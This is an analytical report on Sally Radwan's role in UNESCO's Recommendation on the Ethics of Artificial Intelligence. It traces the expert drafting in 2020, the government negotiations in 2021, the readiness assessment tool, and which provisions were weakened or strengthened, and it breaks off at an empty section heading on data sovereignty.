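# Sally Radwan's role in negotiating UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

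## How UNESCO drafted and negotiated the Recommendation

Golestan (Sally) Radwan is a computer scientist who advised Egypt's communications minister on AI and is now Chief Digital Officer of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). While advising the minister, she worked on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. Her official UNEP biography, *Golestan (Sally) Radwan*, lists UNESCO among the organisations where she served as "an expert and delegate of Egypt". For the Recommendation, these were separate roles. Independent experts wrote the draft in 2020 and government delegates negotiated it in 2021, so what she could have influenced depends on the stage at which she was involved.

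### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, meets every two years and can adopt conventions or recommendations. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, and states do not ratify it. In a recommendation, the General Conference sets out principles and norms and invites each state to put them into effect through laws or other measures that its constitutional practice allows.

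The Recommendation is non-binding, so a state that ignores its provisions breaks no treaty obligation, but states still have some procedural duties. Under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), every member state must submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the close of the session that adopted it, which in this case meant by 24 November 2022. The General Conference also receives and considers states' reports on what they have done. The Right to Education Initiative, an advocacy group, goes further in *UNESCO instruments*, its guide to the agency's texts on education. It interprets states as being "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations, a phrase that does not appear in the constitution.

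UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published edition of the adopted text, says that member states are to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". The experts' draft of September 2020 did not include those words. Governments added them in June 2021 at Russia's request.

### Drafting by independent experts, 2020

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference decided that a recommendation on AI ethics was "timely and relevant" and asked the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, to bring a draft to its next session, in 2021. The Conference already had a preliminary study in which UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology found that no global instrument covered the field.

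That was the earliest date UNESCO's rules allowed, because the Conference may not vote on such a text at the session that commissions it. The rules also set deadlines counted back from the session's opening day, which was 9 November 2021. Governments had to receive a first draft fourteen months before the opening and return their comments ten months before it. A revised draft was due seven months before the opening, and any committee of government experts examining it had to convene at least four months before. These deadlines explain most of the dates below and much of the haste.

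In March 2020 Azoulay appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group, 24 specialists from all of UNESCO's regions. Under UNESCO's general regulations for expert committees, members serve in a private capacity and do not represent a government, even one that selected them. Such a committee gives its findings to the Director-General, who decides how to use them.

The pandemic forced the group online from the start. According to UNESCO's web page on the process, *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, Radwan and five other members coordinated the experts' working groups, which ran for six weeks. From 20 to 24 April the experts held virtual discussions in front of more than 40 observers from member states, UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations, who sent in written comments. Governments could therefore follow the work almost from the first month, but they did not draft the text. The cover page of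 UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, warns that the document "does not necessarily represent the views of the Member States".

UNESCO then opened the first version to outsiders, between June and August 2020. It ran three kinds of consultation, and the cover page of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has the figures:

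- an online public consultation, with more than 800 responses
- regional and subregional meetings held by video with host countries and institutions, with more than 500 participants
- workshops that partner organisations ran for citizens and other interested groups, with about 500 participants

Together these produced more than 50,000 comments, an average of fewer than thirty for each response or participant. The UN's own agencies responded separately through UNSCEB, the board that coordinates the UN system. UNESCO itself led the group that drafted the board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*. The group also included the International Labour Organization, UNICEF and the UN human rights office.

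The experts began reviewing the feedback in mid-August 2020 and met online from 31 August to 4 September to revise the text. More than 100 observers registered for the meeting, some of them from 43 member states. The experts finished the first draft on 7 September.

### From the experts' draft to the negotiating draft

UNESCO sent the experts' first draft to governments in September 2020 and asked for written comments by 31 December. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, and two observers replied. Many of the comments proposed specific new wording. UNESCO's Secretariat, its permanent staff, spent January and February 2021 working the comments into the text. The resulting negotiating draft had four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. It went to member states in March with UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021).

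This step makes it harder to credit a phrase to a person. For example, the preamble's passage on information literacy calls for access to "critical sources of information" in the experts' September draft. The version that governments approved the following June, UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), calls for "independent, pluralistic, trusted sources" and adds a reference to disinformation and hate speech. Comparing the two texts does not show whether the Secretariat changed the passage in the winter, in response to a government's written comment, or delegates changed it during the negotiations. Similarly, a sentence that is in the negotiating draft but not in the September draft is not the expert group's work.

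### Negotiation by governments, April to June 2021

The body that met in April 2021 also consisted of experts, in the sense that governments sent technical and legal specialists. But UNESCO classed it as an intergovernmental meeting, where the chief participants represent their governments and each state has one vote. The main account of the meeting is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), dated 25 June. About 300 participants represented 102 member states and 49 observers, including two states outside UNESCO, the Holy See and the United States. Just over half of UNESCO's members took part in negotiating a text that all 193 would later adopt.

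The first session, held online from 26 to 30 April, went slowly. To speed it up, the chairperson, a Kuwaiti diplomat, proposed four criteria for amendments, and all the member states agreed. Delegates would discuss an amendment only if it was highly important to the countries, concerned the substance of the text, and preserved the effectiveness of a non-binding instrument. They would not discuss amendments that returned to an issue already debated, raised one that another passage might cover, or dealt only with language and style.

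The first criterion probably excluded little, because each government judges importance for itself. The third had more force, because it gave delegates an agreed reason to reject wording that would weaken the text. More generally, the criteria required whoever wanted a change to justify it. If an amendment failed, the existing wording stood, and any sentence that no government contested stayed as the experts or the Secretariat had left it.

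Even so, in five days the delegates got through only 25 of 141 numbered paragraphs, and they left at least five of those in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. (One disagreement, over whether AI systems are "technological" or "socio-technological", was settled in June by dropping the adjective.) At that pace the other 116 paragraphs would have taken more than twenty further days, without counting the preamble, but only five more were scheduled.

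The remedy was a round of intersessional consultations. On 17 May member states received the rest of the text, with the April amendments that met the criteria, and an invitation to send more. A compiled version followed on 31 May. On twelve days between 1 and 18 June, 130 experts from 70 countries worked through paragraphs 26 to 134 in an open-ended working group, which any member state could join. They dealt with over 300 amendments in a little more than 40 hours, an average of about eight minutes each. Since some paragraphs took many hours, a large share of the amendments must have been settled very quickly. The rapporteur credited the delegates who withdrew proposals that nobody else supported.

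Only the plenary, the full meeting of member states, could make decisions, and it approved the text paragraph by paragraph in the second session, from 21 to 25 June. Most paragraphs passed as the consultations had proposed them. Any state could ask to reopen an issue, and several did, but the chairperson allowed only amendments that states had already submitted. He rejected new Russian amendments on that ground, and had earlier refused an Iranian one that missed the deadline. States that reopened a paragraph mostly failed to change it, although some got a phrase added elsewhere. Iran, for example, wanted a late paragraph to mention the UN Charter and got a line in the preamble instead.

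The rapporteur gave no vote counts and described outcomes as consensus. A government that dropped its opposition could ask the rapporteur to note its objection, which is why Iran, Russia, Singapore and a few others are named repeatedly while most delegations are not named at all. The report is therefore a good source on who objected but a poor one on who persuaded others, since it might not mention a delegation whose wording was accepted without dispute.

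The expert group could comment at this stage but could not decide the text. After some states worried that ethical principles might displace human rights law, its chairperson explained what the experts had meant by a preamble paragraph on law and ethics. Governments still insisted on putting human rights law first. In the experts' September draft, ethical values "can powerfully shape" policy measures and legal norms, which became "can help develop and implement" them in the adopted text.

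Global Partners Digital (2021), a civil society group that followed the process, wrote in April that the negotiating draft improved on the 2020 text but left the relationship between ethics and human rights unclear. Its August assessment of the outcome (Global Partners Digital, 2021) counted the stronger place of human rights among the positive changes.

### Adoption in November 2021

The approved text went to the General Conference as UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 14 September. The adopted text keeps the altered preamble passage on information literacy exactly as governments left it in June.

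The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on Tuesday 23 November 2021. The Recommendation itself says it was adopted "on this twenty-third day of November 2021", and Saudi Gazette's *UNESCO member states adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) also gives the Tuesday. UNESCO's web page instead gives 24 November, which was the day the session closed, according to a UNESCO press release of 25 November (2021). UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a Thursday, which would be the 25th, the day Azoulay presented the agreement to journalists in Paris. Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported her recalling that many people had thought common ground among 193 states "extremely hard if not impossible" to reach.

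## Which posts Radwan held, and whether she chaired negotiations

Radwan's documented posts in UNESCO's process all date from the drafting stage in 2020, when she was a vice-chairperson of the expert group and coordinated one of its working groups. She does not appear among the officers who ran the 2021 negotiations, and no available source shows her chairing a session. It is less clear whether she attended as a member of Egypt's delegation.

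### Her posts in the expert group

The 24 experts elected their bureau online, choosing Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as chairperson and Radwan as one of four vice-chairpersons. According to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, UNESCO appointed the group for 24 months. That term covered the 2021 negotiations, so Radwan was presumably still a vice-chairperson while governments amended the draft.

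The working groups did much of the early drafting. UNESCO lists their coordinators as Radwan, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Peter-Paul Verbeek, Robert Kroplewski, Julie Owono Assevini and Yi Zeng. Only the first three also sat on the bureau, which suggests that Radwan had a more central role in the drafting than most of the 24 experts.

It is not clear which working group Radwan coordinated. UNESCO's web page on the process does not match the coordinators to subjects, and her official biographies do not mention the working groups. If she had coordinated a group on data policy, for example, there would be some reason to connect her with the draft's passages on data. Her two posts show that she had a senior part in the drafting but do not connect her with any particular passage.

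### Who chaired the 2021 negotiations

The intergovernmental meeting had its own bureau, which UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) lists in an annex. No one served on both bureaus.

| Office | Expert group | Intergovernmental meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Chairperson | Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | Adam Al Mulla (Kuwait) |
| Rapporteur | Sang Wook Yi | Immolatrix Linda Geingos (Namibia) |
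| Vice-chairpersons | Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan, Peter-Paul Verbeek | Alberto Merchante (Spain), Meta Bole (Slovenia), José Cruz Pineda Castillo (Mexico), Kazi Imtiaz Hossain (Bangladesh) |

UNESCO lists a country for each officer of the meeting but not for the officers of the expert group, whose members served in a personal capacity. The meeting's six officers came from six regions, and Kuwait was the only Arab state among them. If the meeting allocated its posts by region, as the list suggests, no post was left for an Egyptian.

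The same bureau served for both formal sessions. Al Mulla also led the intersessional consultations, with the bureau's support, so Radwan did not chair the twelve days of talks in June.

Al Mulla encouraged delegates to form open-ended working groups on questions that divided them. In April, one of these groups drew up a list of grounds for non-discrimination, such as race, gender, age and disability. The plenary did not approve the list then, but states returned to it in June and put it into four paragraphs. The rapporteur did not record who led the group. Radwan could have led it, but there is no evidence that she did, and that would have been a much smaller role than chairing the negotiations.

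The rapporteur's report does not mention Radwan or Egypt. It leaves most delegations unnamed, so Egypt may have spoken often or not at all. The rapporteur recorded an intervention by only one member of the expert group, its chairperson, Ruttkamp-Bloem.

The final report refers readers to a separate preliminary report for the substance of the April session. That preliminary report could clarify Radwan's role, and a list of participants would show whom Egypt sent. Brief searches in English and Arabic found no Egyptian government statement describing her part in the talks, and no claim by Radwan or anyone else that she chaired them.

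Such a claim could easily arise, however, because several accounts treat her personal seat in the expert group as Egypt's. In August 2020, Alaa El-Din's *Egypt makes great strides in implementing AI national strategy* reported that Egypt "was chosen as a member" of the group, and the technology magazine Intelligent CIO reported that it "was elected". *OECD Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* (2024) even describes Egypt as "later elected as vice-chair" of the group.

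Strictly, all three are wrong, because UNESCO's Director-General appointed individuals, who elected Radwan. Egypt's communications ministry supported the OECD review, and Radwan was among the people interviewed for it, so the review does not independently confirm a national role. A reader told that "Egypt" was vice-chair of a UNESCO body on AI ethics could reasonably but mistakenly assume that this body was the meeting where governments negotiated.

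### "Expert and delegate of Egypt"

The best evidence that Radwan had some part in the negotiations is her official UNEP biography, which describes her as an "expert and delegate of Egypt" in her work with UNESCO, the OECD, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The same phrase appears in ITU's *Golestan Radwan* (2023) and in a version of the UNEP biography dated July 2026, which leaves out the names of the organisations.

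One phrase in the biography covers four organisations and two roles. Radwan may have been an expert at UNESCO and a delegate elsewhere, or she may have been both at UNESCO. The second reading is quite plausible, because governments sent technical specialists to the 2021 meeting and Radwan was the minister's adviser on exactly this subject. But the biography gives no date or meeting, and being a delegate would not show that she chaired negotiations.

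Radwan's biography does not mention her chairing the negotiations, but that is weak evidence that she didn't. The biography credits her with having "championed and led" two regional working groups, yet it leaves out her vice-chairmanship of the expert group, even though UNESCO documents that post.

The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute that followed the drafting as a national observer, published an interview with Radwan titled *Worldwide harmonisation AI can harm regional values*. In it, she expected difficulty "as we go into the negotiation phase between member states". She may have meant that she would take part, or "we" may have referred to everyone involved in UNESCO's project. The interview was published before the negotiations began, so it cannot show what she did in them.

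### An independent expert who advised a government

The Rathenau Instituut introduced Radwan both as the Egyptian minister's adviser and as one of UNESCO's "24 independent experts". UNESCO's rules allowed experts serving in a private capacity to also hold government jobs.

Radwan's government job was closely related to her work on the Recommendation. She led the development of Egypt's national AI strategy, published under the name of the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which the communications minister chairs. Influence abroad was one of the strategy's four pillars. Plans for the first phase, from 2020 to 2022, included "international positioning" in UNESCO and other organisations, and the strategy set a target of expert representation in at least three international organisations active in responsible AI.

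So Egypt could also count a seat that was personal under UNESCO's rules towards one of its policy targets. But Egypt may have set that target after Radwan joined the expert group. The published strategy cites figures from November 2020, eight months after she joined, and may partly have described what Egypt already had.

Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, another member of the expert group, also had government ties. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* describes her as a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council and a former AI adviser to the Saudi government. It does not date those posts, so they may not have overlapped with her work for UNESCO.

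Someone who works in a ministry knows what a ministry can carry out, and a draft by academics alone might have been harder for governments to apply. The worry is that including such a person gives a government early influence over a text that independent people are supposed to write. There is no record of Egypt instructing Radwan, and one member out of 24 could hardly have imposed a national position on the others.

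Radwan's double position makes it harder to attribute ideas. An Egyptian priority could have entered the text through Radwan in 2020, through the government's written comments that winter, or through Egypt's delegates in 2021. Radwan does not always separate these in the interview, where "we" sometimes means the expert group, sometimes means Egypt, and in a few places could mean either.

### The Arab consultation of August 2020

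Egypt's ministry and UNESCO also hosted an online consultation on the first version of the text on 10 and 11 August 2020. More than 30 experts from the Arab region took part, according to India Education Diary's *The draft text of the UNESCO Recommendation*. Alaa El-Din described it as the only meeting of its kind in the region and listed participants from government, business, the media, science, the arts and non-governmental organisations. UNESCO's offices in Cairo, Beirut and Rabat had already held three online sessions in July for Arabs aged 15 to 24, with more than 60 participants.

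The expert group began reviewing the feedback only days after the meeting, so the meeting had a chance to influence its work. Radwan worked for the ministry that hosted the consultation and helped lead the group that received its results. Her name does not appear in the published accounts of the meeting, so her part in organising or running it is unknown. She later told the Rathenau Instituut what had been learned from the regional consultations, but did not say which of them she had attended.

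The accounts also give little detail about what the participants wanted changed. The minister, Amr Talaat, used much of his opening speech to describe Egypt's own programme, and press coverage had the same focus. Egypt Today's *Egypt takes great steps to implement its artificial intelligence strategy* (2020) covered his training plans for civil servants, a new innovation centre and a new data protection law. Ghaith Fariz, who directed UNESCO's science bureau for the Arab states, spoke more directly about the Recommendation. He argued that it mattered even more to the region because some Arab countries lagged behind the rest of the world in technology, and he linked it to an existing Arab charter on the ethics of science and technology. These accounts do not list any Arab amendments that one could look for in the September draft.

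### The African Union and Arab League working groups

Radwan's biography claims only regional leadership for her. Under the strategy, Egypt was to propose two working groups on AI, one in the African Union and one in the Arab League, and to produce a unified strategy through each. According to Egypt Independent, Radwan told the Cairo ICT technology conference that Egypt had proposed the African group the month before, and that it would let the continent present a unified position.

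According to the OECD, the African group was to define a common African stance on the ethics of AI and its effects on education and the economy, set up a shared framework for training, collaborate on large projects in fields such as agriculture, and draft a strategy for the whole continent. The group's aims at its second meeting, which Egypt hosted in Cairo, included an active role in global discussions of AI, according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group*. The Arab group's meetings produced a first draft of a common Arab strategy.

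The OECD describes Egypt as the chair of both groups, while UNEP credits Radwan with leading them. A later profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Amr Farouk Safwat*, names Safwat, who represents Egypt on the African Union's technical committee for communications, as the African group's current chair. Radwan may have chaired the group before him, or she may have led its work without holding the formal title. Either way, she had a leading part in two intergovernmental groups on AI at about the time of the UNESCO process, which may also have caused confusion about what she chaired.

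UNESCO's text mentioned the two groups for a time. A preamble paragraph in the negotiating draft noted existing work on AI ethics by other intergovernmental organisations, ending with the African Union's and Arab League's working groups. The draft cited published guidelines from the European Union and a recommendation from the OECD, but only the "work" of the African and Arab groups, probably because they had not yet published anything comparable.

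In June 2021, delegates moved the whole paragraph to an annex of the rapporteur's report, along with two others that listed UN reports and private initiatives. UNESCO recorded that they did so because long lists are hard to make complete and soon go out of date. Iran objected and wanted the lists dropped altogether because states had not agreed on their content.

The decision also removed the Council of Europe, the European Union, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 from the same paragraph, so it was not a judgment on Egypt's initiatives. But the African and Arab groups had less published work and more to gain from recognition in a text that 193 states would adopt. The rapporteur did not record who first proposed naming these groups, or whether Egypt tried to keep them in the text.

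## Readiness assessment and the fear of a weakened text

Before the negotiations began, Radwan told the Rathenau Instituut she worried that governments might dilute the Recommendation until it had little effect. She said the expert group's answer was a readiness assessment, a tool for finding out how prepared a country is to apply the text. She explained the reasoning for this idea more fully than for anything else in the draft, and both the idea and the worry can be checked against the later texts.

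### Why unequal countries might weaken a text

Radwan had taken part in many similar efforts in other international organisations. In her account, a draft looks strong at the start, but negotiators keep watering it down, and in the end "it becomes so generic that it means very little". UNESCO needed wording that every member state could accept but that would still be "relevant and applicable on the ground".

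Countries start from very different positions. If a provision has to suit every state on the day of adoption, the least prepared states have good reason to ask for something weaker. Radwan didn't say this explicitly, but a readiness assessment only addresses dilution if it is true. With the assessment, a state can endorse the whole Recommendation while accepting that some parts are not very relevant to it yet. It finds out how prepared it is, starts with what it can do and leaves the rest for later.

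This seems sensible, but it deals with only one cause of dilution. A government may want weaker wording because it can't carry out a provision or because it doesn't want to, and extra time helps only in the first case. It also lets a government go on saying "not yet" indefinitely. The adopted text sets no date by which a state should reach any particular stage of readiness.

### Finland and Egypt

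Radwan gave the example of a Finnish representative who talked about training the population in AI. Training 1% of Finland's 5.5 million people means training 55,000. In Egypt, 1% is about a million people, "maybe 40% of whom are illiterate to begin with".

The 40% figure is too high. Egypt's 2017 census found that about 26% of people aged ten and over were illiterate. She did say "maybe", though, and the gap with Finland is very large on either figure.

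The example is weaker in another respect, because size alone doesn't make the task harder per person. Egypt has about eighteen times as many people to train as Finland, but it also has a much larger population from which to draw teachers. And a government that wanted to train 1% of its people in AI would presumably start with those who can read. The difference in starting level does support her point, since an Egyptian programme meant to reach everyone would have to begin with reading, whereas a Finnish one can begin with AI.

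The experts had already made some allowance for this. In May 2020, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) included a provision for states to promote "prerequisite skills" for AI education, including basic literacy and numeracy, especially in countries with notable gaps. But that provision did not help such countries decide which of the other provisions could wait.

### Education before consultation

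Radwan thought the same problem had affected the consultations on the draft. She told the Rathenau Instituut that it is "very hard to get everyone's opinion on something that they don't fully understand", and that people in many parts of the world did not know enough about AI to judge the document. She found large differences everywhere, so she did not see this as a divide between developed and developing countries.

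She said that ideally a huge global effort to educate people would have come before the ethics framework, but that this wasn't possible "for many reasons". One reason was surely UNESCO's tight timetable.

Waiting would not obviously have been better. Radwan also said that the existing standards for AI ethics mostly represented particular countries, regions and companies. Several more years of public education would have left those standards without a global alternative for longer. Still, her complaint is a reason not to make too much of the 50,000 comments UNESCO received, since their number doesn't show that the people affected understood what they were commenting on.

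UNESCO expresses a similar concern in the preamble of the adopted text, which refers to a "digital and civic literacy deficit" that limits the public's ability to engage with AI. Those words are not in the experts' September draft, so they are not evidence that Radwan influenced the wording.

### From the first version to the adopted text

The May version had no readiness assessment. For monitoring, UNESCO suggested an observatory, a way for states to comment on each other's initiatives, and a "compliance meter" that AI developers could use to measure their own adherence. The preamble recognised the "different circumstances of different countries", but the text gave governments no method for assessing their own.

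The assessment first appeared in the September draft, so the experts added it while revising the text after the summer consultations. This fits Radwan's statement that "we have included" it. No available source identifies who proposed it. It could have come from her, from another expert or from one of the consultations.

That draft committed UNESCO to developing a method to help states identify where they stood on dimensions including technology, the economy, education, law, infrastructure and culture. The experts called readiness "a dynamic status" to be judged at specific moments, which suggests that a country could repeat the assessment as it progressed. The chapter on monitoring also listed the method among the ways UNESCO could support states. In the same draft, the compliance meter had become an "assessment guide" for everyone involved with AI.

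The negotiating draft of spring 2021 kept the assessment in the same paragraph and offered it to "Member States". During the intersessional consultations in June, delegates changed this to "interested Member States". The new wording appears in both halves of the paragraph in UNESCO's edition of the text that governments approved on 25 June, and in the adopted text.

Other changes were small. Between the September draft and the adopted text, the promised methodology for ethical impact assessment, a companion tool for judging particular AI systems, changed from a "globally accepted" one to a "UNESCO" one. In the monitoring chapter, "readiness methodology" became "UNESCO readiness assessment methodology". The tool is still for "Member States" there, without "interested", so either delegates overlooked the passage or they thought one mention of the word was enough.

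### Russia's objections

Russia was not satisfied with the outcome of the consultations and returned to the subject in the second session. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, it wanted both the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment to be available "upon request". It also wanted "ethical impact assessment" written in lower case, presumably to make it look less like a formal instrument. More broadly, Russia objected to the chapter on monitoring and evaluation, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that such an extensive chapter was premature for so new a subject.

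The chairperson ruled out Russia's amendments because they were new. Many states also disagreed with their substance, replying that UNESCO routinely sets standards, develops methods and helps countries build capacity, and that the phrase "interested Member States" already made clear that UNESCO would work only with states that wanted it to. UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences added that the agency had done similar work for many earlier instruments. Russia reserved its position.

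Whether the tool is for "interested" states or available "upon request" makes little practical difference, because a government can decline the assessment under either wording. The dispute matters more because it shows a difficulty with Radwan's plan. She presented the assessment as a way to make a strong text easier to accept, since it would give governments room. Russia saw it as a form of outside evaluation and wanted to limit it, so the provision meant to prevent a weaker text also had to be defended.

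### Did governments water the text down?

Radwan made her prediction between the September draft and the start of negotiations, so comparing that draft with the adopted text is a reasonable test of it. The differences between the two texts reflect the Secretariat's revisions of early 2021 as well as the negotiation, but probably little from the General Conference. According to a briefing from Japan's communications ministry (総務省), *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), Russia, China and others raised further technical amendments there, but the Conference made no substantive change.

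| Subject | First draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| How states apply the provisions | No mention of voluntary application | "on a voluntary basis" |
| Respect for the ethical principles | States and others "must respect" them | States and others "should respect" them |
| Decisions made by algorithm | People have a "right to be aware" | People "should be fully informed" |
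| International legal framework for cooperation on AI | States "should develop and implement" one | No such provision |
| Comparative index of AI ethics policies | UNESCO could publish one | No such provision |
| Legal personality for AI systems | States should not grant it | States should not grant it |
| Protection of whistle-blowers | No such provision | Part of accountability |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No such provision | AI "should not be used" for them |

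The most visible concession is Russia's voluntary clause in the preamble. Several states thought it unnecessary, since nobody disputed that the Recommendation was non-binding. The clause probably had no legal effect, and it may have helped to protect other wording. When delegates turned to the next paragraph, on the role of businesses and other stakeholders, they agreed not to weaken it too much, partly because, according to UNESCO's rapporteur, they had just accepted the voluntary clause. They still softened it. The September draft asked states to ensure that companies assumed "responsibilities", while the adopted text asks that they "play their respective roles".

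The loss of rights language is a more serious example. Some states wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delegates therefore stopped using the word "right" for access to information and for being told about algorithmic processing. They kept it for privacy, although the United Kingdom and Singapore would have preferred the Declaration's narrower protection from "arbitrary interference". The Recommendation isn't binding, so nobody lost an enforceable claim. But campaigners and legislators can't cite it as recognising a right to know when an algorithm has made a decision.

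Yet the same passage gained practical detail. The September draft let people ask a company or public body for an explanation. The adopted text adds that they should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. The provision on machines that imitate people or animals changed in the same way. Users lost a "right" to identify easily whether they are dealing with a living being, but states should now ensure that they can do so, refuse the interaction and ask for a human. These provisions are worded more weakly but cover more, which is not the decline into generalities that Radwan described.

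Her description fits the two deletions better. In May 2020 the experts had asked states only to "consider" an international legal framework. By September they wanted states to develop and implement one, and by June 2021 the provision had gone. The comparative index also disappeared. It would have let outsiders compare countries' policies, which is a way for a non-binding text to put pressure on governments. But a poor ranking might have led a government with little capacity to avoid the readiness assessment altogether.

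Against these losses, delegates kept several provisions over objections:

- The refusal of legal personality for AI systems goes back to the experts' first version and had strong support in June. Japan thought it important "not to close the door" on the question.
- Whistle-blower protection entered the text only after September 2020, so it was an addition to the experts' work. Russia and Iran said it would be meaningless under their national law.
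- A sentence on transparency allows for the sharing of code or datasets where there are serious threats to human rights. The May version had suggested that transparency did not usually go so far. Singapore warned about privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, but the sentence stayed.
- Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation. A large majority refused, having already agreed in the consultations not to weaken the text in this way.

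Some provisions also became stricter. In September the experts asked public bodies to assess whether adopting an AI system would breach human rights law. The adopted text adds that they should prohibit its use if it would breach that law. The requirement for a final human decision originally covered matters of life and death, and now also covers decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse.

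Global Partners Digital welcomed the new wording on social scoring and mass surveillance in August 2021. It still wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. It also complained that terms such as "ethical values" and "quality of life" were undefined. This complaint is similar to Radwan's fear of a generic text, but both terms were already in the experts' first version, so governments were not solely to blame for the vagueness.

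Overall, her prediction was too pessimistic. Governments weakened some commitments and dropped a few, but much of the text became more specific.

It is much less clear that the readiness assessment contributed to this. In the rapporteur's account, delegates who resisted weaker wording argued that the Recommendation was non-binding anyway and that states' own laws would continue to apply. There is no record of anyone accepting a demanding provision because a readiness assessment would let them postpone it. Most recorded objections were about principle or national law, and more time would not have resolved them. Russia did express concern that parts of the text would be difficult to implement, which the tool was meant to help with, but it evidently was not reassured. The tool may have reassured other governments with little capacity, but the rapporteur did not record why they stayed quiet.

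### The assessment after 2021

UNESCO did build the tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology. A UNESCO flyer describes it as a way for governments to see where they stand in relation to the Recommendation and fine-tune their regulation. The ethical impact assessment is for developers of AI systems.

UNESCO's staff largely turned the idea into a method. According to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, the Secretariat began with desk research to break the dimensions listed in the Recommendation into more concrete indicators. A High-Level Expert Group on implementation, separate from the group that drafted the Recommendation, gave guidance. The document also sets out a work plan for each participating country, including which kinds of national bodies should take part and how they and UNESCO should divide the work. Radwan's drafting group had proposed the idea in 2020 and promised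 to develop it, but had not specified any of these details.

There was some demand for such help. At the 2021 General Conference, some developing countries said they hoped for future support, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). Egypt's readiness assessment dates from 2025, five years after the experts included the tool in their draft.

The assessment could also help with a problem that Global Partners Digital raised during the negotiations. In April 2021, the group objected in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that the draft contained around 100 detailed policy recommendations and did not indicate which mattered most. It feared that provisions on impact assessment and human oversight would get lost among advice on topics such as the use of AI in museums. A government that knows its weak points can choose where to begin, but it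 may begin with whatever is easiest, whereas Global Partners Digital wanted the provisions that matter most for human rights to come first. A completed assessment is evidence of where a country stands, but it does not show that the government has since changed a law or stopped using a harmful system.

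## Local needs, data sovereignty, cultural values and development

Radwan told the Rathenau Instituut that AI products should suit local markets, that countries should have sovereignty over data, and that AI should not erode cultural values. She also said that Egypt saw AI mainly as a means of development.

The Recommendation has provisions on local needs, data sovereignty, cultural values and development. Twenty-four experts wrote the draft together, and many other countries had the same aims, so matching wording does not prove that Radwan wrote any of these provisions.

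### Products made for other markets

When the interviewer asked which issues mattered most from an African and Arab perspective, Radwan first named trust. She then described "a huge concern" that large multinationals impose AI products on the region without assessing what local markets need, and often without training them on local data. She said that in many cases these products are "misleading and just plain wrong and damaging".

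Radwan didn't name a product, but it is well known that a machine-learning system learns patterns from the people in its training data and may make more mistakes about people who differ from them. She had worked in the industry as director of AI products at the digital health company Babylon Health.

To address the problem, she said, "we insisted on including a need for the feasibility and the localisation" of products in some of the policy actions. Given the interview's date, she almost certainly meant the September draft.

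The word "localisation" is not in that draft, and "feasibility" appears once, about whether developers can explain an algorithm. But several provisions in UNESCO's September draft do bear on her complaint:

- Public authorities should assess whether adopting AI is appropriate at all before they choose a method.
- When states deal with bias in training data, they should pay particular attention to regions where data are scarce.
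- Communities should have access to AI systems in the languages of their choice.
- States should act against monopolies, because poorer countries are more vulnerable to "exploitation by large technology companies".

The May version already included the check on whether AI is appropriate. The sentences on scarce data, languages and large technology companies were new in September, so "we insisted" more likely refers to them.

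The wording closest to "localisation" was added after the September draft, so Radwan can't have been referring to it. Under the adopted text, states should promote access to AI systems "with locally relevant content and services", as well as diversity in training data that reflects their populations.

The criticism of big companies became milder. The warning about "large technology companies" became one about "abuses of market dominance", and instead of having to "regulate and intervene" against monopolies, states had to take "appropriate steps" to ensure competitive markets. But UNESCO's adopted text adds that developers in countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they export to countries without any, and should also respect the importing country's laws and practices.

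This discourages companies from treating poorer countries as places where lower standards apply. It does less to address Radwan's complaint, since a product can meet every ethical standard of its home country and still work badly on Egyptian data. Testing would help more. The adopted text provides for pre-release testing, "including in real-world conditions if needed", of systems that may endanger human rights, but not for testing them in each country where a company sells them.

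The nearest recorded dispute concerned companies that operate across borders. Iran wanted a paragraph on the private sector's human rights duties to mention companies "with extra-territorial impacts". According to UNESCO's rapporteur, most states refused because this would leave out companies without such impacts and because other paragraphs already covered Iran's concern. As a compromise, they put the phrase in the paragraph on transparency.

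### Sovereignty over data

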